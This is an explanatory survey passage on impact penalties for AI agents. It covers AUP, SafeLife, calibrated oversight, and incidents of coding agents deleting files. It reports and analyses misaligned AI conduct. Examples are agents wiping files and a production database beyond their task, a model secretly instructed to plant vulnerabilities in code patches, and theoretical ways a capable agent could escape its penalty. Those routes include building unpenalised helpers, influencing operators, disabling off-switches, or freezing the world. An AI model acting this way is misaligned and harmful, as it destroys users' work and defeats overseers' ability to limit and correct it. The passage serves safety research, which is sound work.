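For comparison, the researchers trained another agent with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. This agent caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent when removing red patterns and when building among more green cells, but it earned less reward on every task. Where yellow cells appeared at random, it usually wandered and earned nothing.

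AUP's advantage is that it penalises changes only lightly if they are easy to undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, its ability to achieve any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). At the γ of 0.97 used in SafeLife, this limit is about 2 when k is 2 and about 26 when k is 50, out of a possible 33. The AUP agent could move crates freely, unlike the agent with the cruder penalty.

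The results are less reliable than the percentages suggest. The researchers tested the agents on their training levels, usually eight at a time, and performance depended on which levels the game had generated. In a separate comparison of settings on the easy building task, AUP's default version earned 98% of the reward but caused just over half the side effects, compared with 28% in the main test. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, though even the worst AUP setting caused fewer than PPO did. When the final λ went above 0.5, the agent eventually stopped moving. Because AUP shapes only what the agent learns, the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

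It is also unclear why one auxiliary reward worked. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the agent's ability at many goals, so any one of them could serve as the auxiliary reward. But the agent did worse with four or eight auxiliary rewards, whereas adding more had helped in the gridworlds. A random reward without the compressing network worked well only on the task with yellow cells. The AUP agent also learned faster than PPO on some tasks, so part of the penalty's benefit may have come from helping it learn the task. That would be useful, but it would be little evidence of whether AUP measures impact.

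Turner and colleagues warned that an agent's distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary values. In 2021 Turner expected AUP to solve a significant part of the side-effect problem for a system that has less than human ability and serves one person, but he expected problems when the system has no body. For example, a program that deletes records on a remote server may remain just as able to pursue its other goals.

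### Adding other people's options

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP, like relative reachability, protects only the agent's own options. An agent can also have good reason to cause an irreversible change for someone else's sake. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) study this in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, using a gridworld based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in.

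The "self-imagination" agent learns Q-values for random rewards, as in AUP, and uses them in two terms. One penalises actions that lower the agent's own values. The other adds the average change in those values, calculated as if the agent were in the other person's position. An agent that enters a vat in this world stays trapped until the episode ends, so it learns from experience that its Q-values there are low. Smashing an occupied vat raises the values at that position, so the agent is rewarded for it.

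Tong and colleagues tested the two terms separately. When an empty vat was in the agent's way, only 4% of vats stayed intact with no added term, compared with 99.5% with the penalty. When the vat held a person, the agent without a penalty rescued them in 98.7% of episodes, but only because the vat was on its route. The penalty cut this to 0.3%. With both terms, the agent rescued the person in 99.8% of episodes and left 99.2% of empty vats intact.

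These tests show how a penalty on change can prevent a rescue, even one that would have happened by accident, but they are weaker evidence for the remedy. The worlds were small grids built around this conflict, and in those where someone was trapped, the second term alone did about as well as both together. The remedy also assumes that the other person's prospects resemble the agent's own. The penalty counts only losses, so it would give the agent no reason to leave its off-switch alone, and none of the tests included an off-switch.

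### AUP as one part of a corrigible agent

A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown without trying to prevent or provoke them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes one with five objectives in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The fourth is a version of AUP for an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. It averages the changes in what the agent expects of k auxiliary measures:

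Penalty = (1/k) · Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Here b is the agent's belief about the state before it acts, b′ is its belief afterwards, and each uᵢ scores a feature of the state between 0 and 1, such as whether the off-switch works. If an action lowers the agent's confidence that the switch works from 95% to 60%, that feature contributes 0.35 before averaging. Unlike the original AUP, which uses Q-values, this version compares features of the state directly.

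Ranking low impact above the task replaces the choice of λ. If the task can be worth anything from −B to B, the agent can never gain more than 2B by accepting an impact. The weight on low impact must therefore be more than 2B/c times the task's weight, where c is the smallest impact the designer wants to rule out. With B = 10 and c = 0.1, the factor is 200. No task reward can then outweigh an impact of that size. This is safer than a weak penalty, but it prevents the agent from doing its job if every way of doing it changes the auxiliary measures by more than c.

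Nayebi proves that the best policy for a single decision always waits for approval, tells the truth and keeps the impact penalty at zero. He also gives an upper bound on the probability that an imperfect agent will fail. If its planning error and its error in estimating the objectives are both 0.02, the combined error is 0.02 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.1. If all three safety margins are 10, the probability of failure is at most 0.1 × 3/10, or 3%.

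The theorem for longer tasks does not cover agents that plan far ahead. It assumes that each safety margin exceeds 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible task term. The margin for low impact is smaller than the low-impact weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the other three safety weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent values a reward two steps away at most about 1% as much as an immediate one.

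Both theorems also require the estimated objectives to be nearly correct in every possible history, including those unlike anything in training. Nayebi says the remaining work concerns data coverage and generalisation. According to him, current AUP signals for language models work in chats of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words) but would need richer data for agents that use tools for hours. Keeping estimates accurate under unfamiliar conditions is a central aim of robustness research, so an impact penalty that the agent has to learn may depend on progress in robustness, which Critch ranks below impact regularisation.

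## How strong the penalty should be

In the vase example, only a penalty weight between 2 and 4 kept the robot from either breaking the vase or standing still. That range was easy to find because there were only three plans and their scores were known. For a real agent, the designer has to choose the weight without a list of plans or their consequences.

According to Lindner and colleagues, λ is hard to choose partly because it usually has to convert units. If the reward is in euros and the deviation is in kilograms of waste, λ sets how many euros a kilogram is worth. They also quote a looser reading, in which λ reflects how badly the designer thinks the reward may be misspecified. This suggests that λ should be higher when the designer trusts the reward less, but it doesn't give a specific value.

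A weight that works in one place can also fail in another. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points per room, the measure counts displaced objects, and the weight λ is 2. The robot will clean an office where it must move four objects, since it scores 2, but not a nursery where it must move twenty toys, since it would score −30. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing the weight, along with the baseline and deviation measure, in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. They compare this to testing a trading program on historical prices and then on deliberately extreme inputs.

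### Lowering the weight from a high start

Turner explains that raising λ gradually in SafeLife let the agent learn its task first and then learn to earn the same reward with fewer side effects. This order is acceptable in a game, where damage during training harms nobody.

Armstrong and Levinstein consider the opposite order for a powerful AI. The designer starts with a penalty weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lowers it gradually until the AI first does something useful. The procedure assumes that safe, useful plans appear before harmful ones as the weight falls.

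If doing nothing scores 0, a plan with reward u and impact d becomes worthwhile once λ falls below u/d. As λ falls, the first plan to become worthwhile is therefore the one with the most reward per unit of impact, which may not be the one with the least impact. Suppose a careful plan has a reward of 5 and an impact of 2, and a dangerous plan has an impact of 12. The table shows the totals for two possible values of the dangerous plan's reward.

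| λ | Careful plan | Dangerous plan, reward 27 | Dangerous plan, reward 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | −21 | −10 |
| 3 | −1 | −9 | 2 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 14 |

When the dangerous plan's reward is 27, the careful plan is best only if λ is between 2.2 and 2.5. A designer who lowers λ by 1 at a time sees the agent do nothing at 3 and choose the dangerous plan at 2. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might take a million steps through the "do nothing" range and reach dangerous behaviour on the next. Smaller steps would help in this case, but not if the dangerous plan's reward is 38. As λ falls, the dangerous plan then becomes worthwhile at about 3.17, before the careful plan does, and no value of λ makes the careful plan best.

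Armstrong and Levinstein's bounded task score addresses this problem if the AI can easily get close to the maximum. With a maximum of 6, the dangerous plan beats the careful one only when λ is below 0.1, so the safe range is 0.1 to 2.5. But this depends on the deviation measure capturing most of the damage. If it gave the dangerous plan an impact of 2.3 instead of 12, that plan would again be the first to appear as λ is lowered.

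The designer also has to recognise when to stop. Naiff and Goel doubt that people can always tell when λ has left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't. A plan that looks useful and harmless could already be dangerous.

There may also be no safe range. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that news that the AI had done anything could influence economic policy or AI development, so every useful action might count as a large impact. They prefer to allow particular effects that people want. In one of their examples, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each AI is required to have a low impact only if the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss anyway, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. Both AIs therefore give the correct coordinates, and the laser deflects the asteroid. This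 fails if the AIs can move around and see that they are both running.

### Penalties that can grow without bound

On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes a proposed penalty that someone wrote on a whiteboard as a fraction, X/Y. In some imaginable universes Y could be very close to zero, making the penalty enormous. An agent with this penalty would spend all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties.

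Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance of a penalty of 10¹⁵. At λ = 1, this lowers the agent's expected score by a million points, so halving the chance is worth 500,000 points, and a task worth 10 points hardly matters. Lowering λ to 0.00001 would make halving the chance worth only 5 points, but a more ordinary accident with a penalty of 100 would then subtract just 0.001.

Yudkowsky's rule is that a scenario's penalty must not grow faster than its probability shrinks. With infinitely many possible scenarios, the penalty has to grow more slowly than that. If each scenario is a tenth as likely as the one before and its penalty is ten times as large, each adds the same amount to the expected penalty, so the total is infinite. The problem might not appear during training if the agent becomes able to imagine such unlikely scenarios only later.

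A cap on the penalty would prevent this, but the cap determines how much risk the agent will accept. If the task is worth 6 points and the largest possible penalty, after weighting, is 100, the agent will accept almost a 6% chance of catastrophe to complete it. Reducing that to one in a million would require a cap of 6 million. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted an unbounded penalty, but one of their measures is the largest change the AI makes to the probability of any coarse description of the world, so it cannot exceed 1. With that measure, only a large weight can make the penalty large.

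### A penalty or a hard limit

A designer could instead forbid any plan whose impact exceeds a fixed limit and let the agent choose the best of the rest. With a limit of 3, the agent in the table picks the careful plan however large the dangerous plan's reward is. The designer could also start with a limit of zero and raise it. The careful plan becomes available at 2 and the dangerous one only at 12, which leaves a wide margin.

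Lindner and colleagues describe λ as a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets how heavily a constraint counts in the objective. At the right λ, the penalised problem has the same solution as one with a hard limit, so a designer can use λ to express a constraint. The match is imperfect when the agent chooses from a list of separate plans. Any plan selected by some λ is also the best plan under some limit, but when the dangerous plan is worth 38, no λ gives the same result as a limit of 3.

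The limit has to apply to each outcome. If it applied only to the average, the agent could choose the dangerous plan a quarter of the time and otherwise do nothing, for an average impact of 3 and an average reward of 9.5. A hard limit also gives the agent no reason to reduce an impact already within the limit. The agent would accept an impact of 2.9 instead of 0.1 for the slightest gain in reward, whereas a penalty would discourage this. A designer could combine a limit with a penalty, but both depend on the deviation measure giving dangerous plans a high impact.

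### Adjusting the weight from feedback

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) identifies three limitations of AUP: the designer has to compute Q-values for the auxiliary rewards, has no principled way to choose λ, and gets no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm.

The proposed method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), replaces the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. For each action a in state s, it adds up how far the overseers' scores, qᵢ, differ from their scores for a cautious baseline action, a₀:

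Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The system then chooses the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the main agent's own score for the action. It doesn't divide by a scale as AUP does, because λ adjusts to the size of the scores. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, which corresponds to a harm rate of 1 in 20.

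The researchers prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most:

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

λ₀ is the starting weight, and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the baseline action. If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and the other values are as above, the bound is 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.4% after 3,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen, but it requires several assumptions:

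- The baseline action never causes a loss.
- The overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the baseline at least slightly, so that its penalty is above zero.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and λ₀ is at most λ̄ + η.
- The system observes the true loss after every action.

The last assumption can be relaxed. If the loss arrives up to D steps late, the bound rises by D/n. Random errors that average zero add a term that shrinks over time, but a consistent error can shift the long-run rate. For example, if a reviewer always misses one kind of harm, λ will not rise in response to it.

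Poor overseers make the system more cautious because they require a larger λ. If the main agent prefers a harmful action to the baseline by at most B points, and the overseers give every harmful action a penalty of at least κ, then λ = B/κ is enough to prevent harm. With B = 1, λ is 2 if κ is 0.5 and 20 if κ is 0.05. Meeting the target is weak evidence that the overseers recognise harm, because the system can also meet it by choosing the baseline more often.

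The method resembles lowering λ from a high starting value, except that it raises λ again after something goes wrong. It suits frequent harms that people can repair. If the target were one catastrophe per million actions, with η = 0.3, the system would need over three million safe actions to lower λ by 1, and it might discover where the danger began only by causing a catastrophe. The researchers acknowledge that CCO controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and they recommend also monitoring individual actions in those cases.

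### Tests on code, games and a changing gridworld

In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, at different levels of effort, for each of 300 real software issues in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security vulnerability in the highest-effort patch. The other two patches were always honest, and the lowest-effort one was the baseline. Ten separate calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project.

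| Choice of patch | Vulnerable patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always least effort | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always most effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

CCO stayed close to its targets, but the benefit was small. At the 5% target, it solved about 7 more issues than the baseline and accepted 15 patches with planted vulnerabilities. Few software teams would want that trade. The table omits always choosing the medium-effort patch, which would have accepted no planted vulnerabilities and might have solved more issues than the baseline.

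The rate remained well controlled in further tests. With GPT-5.4 as the main agent and a 5% target, the rate was 7.1% with one overseer and 4.7% with ten. The researchers then raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through a run. CCO's rate was 6.1% during that phase, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

They also tested CCO on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records ethical violations such as theft and deception. In *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target cut violations from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, it cut them from 21.5% to 10.9% and kept about 91%. But the baseline in these games was the action Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled as having the fewest violations, and the same labels determined the loss. The system therefore already had access to a model that could identify the safest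 action.

A gridworld experiment compared CCO with AUP at a fixed weight. The agent crossed a grid where animals were common in summer and rare in winter, and it harmed any animals in the cells it entered. Both methods caused harm on about 22.5% of steps, but CCO earned a total reward of 70 and AUP earned 62. In sample runs of 70 steps, CCO did less harm than AUP in summer (61 against 88) and more in winter (55 against 19), when it also explored almost twice as many cells. Across both runs, CCO did slightly more harm (116 against 107). CCO's loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, so harming one animal raised λ as much as harming ten.

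## Whether the penalty would hold for a very capable agent

No penalty weight is safe if the agent can find a harmful plan to which the deviation measure assigns a small score. An agent that maximises reward minus penalty has a reason to look for such plans, because they earn the full reward with almost no penalty. Suppose the measure wrongly assigns a near-zero score to one in a million harmful plans. An agent that compares a hundred harmful plans would have about a 0.01% chance of finding one of these errors, while an agent that compares ten million would find about ten.

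When a penalty rules out an agent's best plan, the next best is often a close variant that the definition of impact doesn't cover. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem.

The guarantee in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* weakens for a similar reason. The necessary weight is inversely proportional to κ, the smallest penalty on any harmful action, and errors in the overseers' scores can reduce κ by up to twice their total size. If κ is 0.5, a total error of 0.2 could cut it to 0.1, which would make the necessary weight five times as large. A total error of 0.25 could leave a harmful action with no penalty.

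*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general version of this worry for fixed objectives that score only outcomes. In its model, the agent knows its environment and optimises an approximation of what the designer wants. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the approximation contains an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. An incompetent agent is safer. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network just falls over, but a superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might rearrange the whole world. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

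The theorem does not directly cover every impact penalty. It assumes that the approximate objective contains no information about the environment beyond what the designer's preferences reveal. A penalty with an inaction baseline does contain such information, because the baseline depends on how the world would develop without the agent. This might make the penalty safer, but nobody has shown that it is enough.

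### A helper whose abilities do not count

AUP and relative reachability measure what the agent itself can do. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), Armstrong argues that they can therefore miss the abilities of a second agent, or subagent, that the first one builds.

In his example, a robot in a long corridor earns a reward when any robot stands on a distant blue button. Devices along the corridor permanently give any robot that reaches them the ability to teleport, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. If the robot is two moves from a device, it needs three steps to reach the red button, so at a discount factor of 0.9 its auxiliary value is 0.9³ = 0.73. One move closer, the value is 0.81. A heavy penalty on changes in this value works as intended, making the robot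 zigzag down the corridor so that it is always two moves from the nearest device.

The penalty fails if the robot can build a helper. The robot stays two moves from a device while building the helper, so its own auxiliary value doesn't change. The helper then gains the ability to teleport and goes to the blue button while the first robot stands still. The measured impact is zero, even though the corridor now contains a very powerful machine.

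This result holds only if the measure refers to one particular agent and that agent can build a helper without changing its own measured abilities. Armstrong gives a general argument that having a helper need not add to the penalty, but he does not prove that an agent could complete every step of building one in a realistic world without incurring a penalty. He expected a superintelligent agent to manage it in most situations, but acknowledged that this was the part of his argument most open to criticism.

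One reader objected that a general-purpose helper might use up resources that the agent could have spent on helpers for its auxiliary goals, which would lower the agent's auxiliary values and trigger the penalty. Armstrong replied that the agent needs to find only one kind of helper that avoids this. Turner called the subagent problem the main open challenge in measuring impact. He thought it was a design flaw that better definitions might fix, not a sign that the measure needed to include human values.

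Armstrong also worked out which penalties a helper could defeat.

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, without reference to the agent | Fails | Holds |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Fails | Holds |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Fails | Mostly fails |

With the stepwise baseline, the first agent can simply stop acting once the helper exists. Each step then matches its baseline exactly, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does. The inaction baseline still compares the world with one in which nobody built a helper, which is a reason to prefer it for capable agents even though it encourages harmful offsetting. The last row is the most troubling for AUP, since limiting gains in power is one of its main purposes. Relative reachability is mainly meant to keep options open, and with the inaction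 baseline, a helper does not undermine that.

Nayebi extends his guarantee for corrigible agents to those that create helper agents, but only under the restrictive conditions of his theorem for longer tasks. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that an attacker has modified will ever stop being corrigible. Anyone inspecting an arbitrary helper before it runs would face much the same difficulty. Nayebi shows that a check is feasible over a fixed period, but a helper could still cause harm afterward.

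### Two agents that could each do the whole task

Arbital credits Armstrong with another case, in which two AIs share a task and either would finish it if the other stopped. Each AI's impact is measured by comparing its plan with doing nothing. The outcome is almost the same either way, so each AI's measured impact is close to zero, even if together they clear a forest.

The problem arises because the baseline removes only one agent at a time. A designer who knew about both agents could measure their full impact by using a baseline in which neither acts. This is harder if the agent builds its own backup. During the first task, the backup seems to add no impact, because the two agents together do only what one would have done. During the next task, each can treat the other as its replacement.

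The designer could require the agent to count the backup's effect on later tasks. But then the agent would have to consider its impact across all its tasks, and Yudkowsky points out that this creates new incentives.

### Holding the world still and influencing the operators

One such incentive is to prevent the world from changing. An agent penalised for distance from a baseline might take control of its surroundings to keep that distance small. Arbital's examples include an AI that edits its programmers to behave as they would have if it had done nothing, and one that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies on its expected course.

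A less extreme AI might build a weather-control system during its first task so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather. Suppose it expects 1,000 tasks worth 3 points each, and each would normally disturb the weather enough to incur a penalty of 5. Without weather control, it would lose 2 points on every task, so it does best by doing nothing. If building the system incurs a single penalty of 500 and prevents all later disturbance, the AI can earn 3,000 − 500 = 2,500 points, so the penalty gives it a reason to take control of the weather.

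This depends on the agent planning across tasks and on the penalty covering effects the agent cannot otherwise avoid. AUP would probably discourage the plan, because controlling the weather would change how well the agent could pursue many other goals. But this assumes AUP counts that control as the agent's own, and the subagent problem arises when it does not.

An agent that plans across tasks may also try to influence which tasks it receives. If two tasks each earn 10 points but one has a penalty of 1 and the other 8, the agent gains 7 points by persuading its operators to choose the first. It has a similar incentive if operators can exempt certain effects from the penalty, because it would benefit if they approved an effect by mistake. Yudkowsky concludes that the designer would have to make the agent indifferent to what its operators approve.

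If the agent planned for only one task at a time, it would have no motive to influence later tasks, and so no motive to build weather control for them. However, it would also ignore the later effects of building a backup, so the designer would need another way to detect backups, such as limiting what the agent can build.

### When the agent understands the world better

A measure can also fail because the agent learns more about the world. A count of affected variables stops working once the agent realises that every plan affects all of them. A formula that adds up the movement of atoms may return zero for every plan if the agent later adopts a theory that contains only quarks, which would leave the agent unrestrained.

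Training might not reveal either flaw, and Yudkowsky warns that the agent may be too intelligent to shut down by the time its model of the world improves. A more intelligent agent would also have new ways to reduce its measured impact, such as editing people's brains so they do not notice its effects.

Counting only foreseeable effects would help with the butterfly effect, but what an agent can foresee also changes as it learns. Yudkowsky adds that such a rule might permit an agent to release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. This objection works against a measure that tracks individuals but is weaker against one that tracks totals, though someone still has to choose which totals matter. If a poison gives each of a million people a 0.1% chance of dying, each person's risk rises only slightly, but the agent can foresee about 1,000 deaths.

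### Measuring impact with the agent's own goal

In 2020, Turner proposed a version of AUP for superhuman agents. He started with a single auxiliary reward for remaining switched on, which seemed a good indicator of power. But a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way to become much better at achieving its own goal without becoming any better at staying on.

He therefore replaced the auxiliary reward with the agent's own goal. By his reasoning, the agent wants power in order to achieve that goal, so it cannot benefit from power without raising the measured value. Three further changes led to this penalty:

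Penalty(s, a) = λ · max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V is the most reward the agent could earn for its own goal from a given state. The action a leads to s′, doing nothing for one step leads to s″, and Q(s, ∅) is the most reward the agent could earn if it first did nothing for a step. The formula leaves out immediate reward, so the agent can collect rewards without a penalty. It counts only increases in V, so the agent can also use up an opportunity without a penalty. It divides by what the agent would lose by doing nothing for a step, because even confining a superintelligent agent may barely lower what it could eventually achieve.

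For example, an agent might be able to earn 100 points from its current state, or 99.9 if it first paused. An action that earns nothing now but leaves 100 points available increases what the agent can earn later by 0.1 compared with pausing. Dividing that increase by the 0.1 the agent would lose by pausing gives the full penalty, λ. Dividing it by the agent's total ability, as the original AUP does, would give only about λ/1,000. An action that immediately earns 0.1 and leaves 99.9 available, as pausing would, incurs no penalty.

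Turner tested the formula in the gridworld with the off-switch. The agent disabled the switch at every λ up to 1 under the simple version of AUP, but only at 0.125 or below under the new version. This is weak evidence about how a superhuman agent would behave, and he left open whether the formula would encourage mild behaviour in richer environments.

The first of the commenters' two main objections was that, depending on the penalty weight λ, the agent might do nothing or pursue its goal without restraint. On the fastest route to a distant reward, every preparatory step incurs a penalty of about λ. If ten such steps lead to a reward worth 1 point, the route is worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.1. Turner replied that an agent maximising its total reward can accept early penalties for a later gain. This is true, but the designer still has to find a λ that allows useful preparation and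 prevents dangerous preparation.

The other objection was that the new formula no longer discourages ordinary side effects. A robot that breaks a vase usually becomes no better at delivering boxes, so it receives no penalty. The proposal gives up much of what AUP achieved in the gridworlds and SafeLife in exchange for a more direct limit on power. Turner also accepted AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's point that ignoring immediate reward is safe only if an agent seeking immediate reward is safe.

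None of these changes solved the subagent problem. Armstrong traced it to the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, which changes the maximum reward it could get and therefore the measured impact. Turner broadly agreed. He thought one of the main remaining problems was the agent's incentive to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible.

Later in 2020, he gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists, assuming the agent pursues the objective as written. For subhuman agents, he gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP solves side-effect problems across an extremely wide range of real tasks.

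### What the penalty is supposed to achieve

These repairs would be easier to judge if researchers agreed on the problem that a penalty should solve. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe it as a game in which an assistant learns its true goal only after a delay. Until then, it should earn reward according to the best available guess and remain able to pursue whatever goal a person reveals. If the chance of learning the goal is p at each step, the assistant should maximise:

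R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)]

E averages over the goals the person might have. The first part is the expected reward in the current state, and V_R(s) is the most reward the assistant could get from that state once it knew the goal. The assistant discounts later values of R′ by (1 − p)γ per step. If the formula is rewritten as a penalty for losing ability compared with inaction, the penalty has a weight of p/(1 − p). That weight is about 0.11 if the person expects to reveal the goal after ten steps on average (p = 0.1), and 1 if they expect to reveal it after two.

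Turner and colleagues tested AUP against this standard in two gridworlds. They trained agents on an incomplete reward and revealed the true goal at step 10. When the side effect was wedging a crate into a corner, AUP scored higher than an agent with no penalty for 780 of 1,000 random goals. When the side effect was bumping into a person, it scored higher for only 493, and the researchers could not explain the difference. AUP did much better in both worlds when the true goal penalised the side effect, and only slightly worse when the true goal was the exact opposite.

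The theory supports keeping options open, but it assumes that people will reveal the true goal whatever the assistant does. A capable agent might prevent them from correcting it, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent seeking to maximise its own power could have an incentive to do so. They also did not derive AUP or any other existing method as a solution to the game. Choosing the baseline and deciding whether to penalise gains as well as losses remained "more of an art than a science".

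### Three requirements for real-world use

Schimpf and Fluri set out three requirements in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* and argue that relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method all fall short. They present no experiments.

A method should provide safety guarantees before the agent first acts in the real world, because no training environment can reproduce everything the agent will meet there, and even a robot fetching coffee could trample a child. Yet all three methods first have to learn how actions affect reachability or future rewards. Estimates learned in a simulation may be wrong outside it, and an agent that learns in the real world has no reliable protection while it learns. Schimpf and Fluri give AUP partial credit for its convergence proof and for results on how to set λ safely, but the proof shows only that the estimates eventually become correct,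 so it does not guarantee safety while the agent is still learning.

A method should also work when the agent sees only part of its surroundings and small errors grow quickly. Relative reachability requires information about every state, and all three methods use simulations whose errors accumulate. The future-task method is the most vulnerable to these errors because it simulates an inactive reference agent from the beginning. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) similarly argues that impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments and that advanced agents therefore need additional safeguards.

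Incomplete observation is a serious difficulty, but it does not rule out a useful penalty. Nayebi, for example, defines impact by changes in the agent's beliefs, and the AUP penalty in SafeLife reduced side effects even though the agent saw only a window of the game. The SafeLife result does not guarantee that a penalty would work in a world that contains people and other capable systems.

The third requirement is that a method allow some large impacts. Schimpf and Fluri imagine that a trustworthy AI might have to prevent others from building a dangerous one, in an extreme case by melting the world's graphics processors. None of the three methods can distinguish between drastic actions that save people and drastic actions that stop people from switching the AI off.

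They also describe how such a threat could disable the future-task method. Its reference agent does nothing, so in the simulation a second AI appears and destroys almost everything. The reference agent then can't complete any future tasks, so the reward for preserving them falls to zero whatever the real agent does. The real agent then has no incentive to avoid side effects, even if it has prevented the second AI from appearing.

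This last requirement conflicts with using low impact to contain a system nobody trusts. People would want the penalty to stop such a system from melting graphics processors, whatever reason it gave. Schimpf and Fluri suggest that people could approve particular high-impact actions, but note that this works only if people understand the consequences.

### Whether developers would use the penalty and training would instil it

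By 2021, Turner had become less hopeful about impact penalties for very capable systems. In an interview on AXRP, he imagined a correctly designed system with a knob that sets how much impact it may have. Competing firms would turn the knob up to get more from their systems, and a single developer going too far might cause a disaster. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of going too far, the chance that at least one did would be about 65%.

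He also said that impact penalties do not address inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its designers intended. The arguments about subagents and backups depend on the agent maximising the formula as written. Training may produce a system that pursues something else. Such a system might never look for these loopholes, but it might also ignore the penalty.

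Turner and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2022 paper. Someone could have a formula for trading off a task against future options and still not know how to make an AI care about that trade-off. They think most of the work towards a low-impact superintelligence begins with understanding how AI systems generalise from their training.

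## Side effects of language-model agents, and what reduces them

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks on a computer. It can edit files, run commands and send messages. The user describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent works out the steps. Its side effects are changes to files, accounts or other people's work that the task did not require, such as a deleted folder or a message to the wrong person.

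A short instruction can lead to a lot of damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the examples "clean the folder" and "reset the branch". A coding agent could carry out either with a command that permanently deletes work the user wanted to keep.

### Why the formal measures do not carry over directly

Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, and a folder of 1,000 files, each either present or deleted, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹. The measure would also be a poor guide to the severity of side effects, as it was in the room with many vases, because permanently deleting one temporary file would score 0.5 and deleting all thousand files just under 1.

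Attainable utility preservation (AUP) needs far fewer values, but it misses harm that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged. For example, an agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong client can still do everything it could do before.

The baseline is also harder to choose. A gridworld agent has an action that does nothing, whereas a language-model agent can stop, ask a question or decline the task, and each leaves the user in a different position. Stopping can also do harm. If an agent moving a shop's database stops after switching off the old server but before starting the new one, the shop stays closed.

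Finally, the general formula subtracts a penalty from a numerical task reward, but a user who types "free up some space on my laptop" supplies no such number. Deleting files is also the task here, so whether the loss of a particular video counts as a side effect depends on what the user meant.

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value, so it may not need to be told that family photos matter more than cached web pages. It could therefore fill in some of the environment reward that designers find hard to write. But an agent may still not act on what it has learned, or may make a mistake while trying to.

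### Deleted files and a lost database

Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, collected three developers' complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model used for coding. Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, reported that it wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Bruno Lemos lost a live production database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" that nobody had asked for. Joey Kudish reported that the model deleted files it should not have touched.

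All three had given the agent full access to their machines, with no sandbox (an isolated area that limits which files and networks a program can reach). We can't tell from three complaints how often such deletions happen. We also can't conclude that the model is more careful inside a sandbox, because it may be unable to reach the files there.

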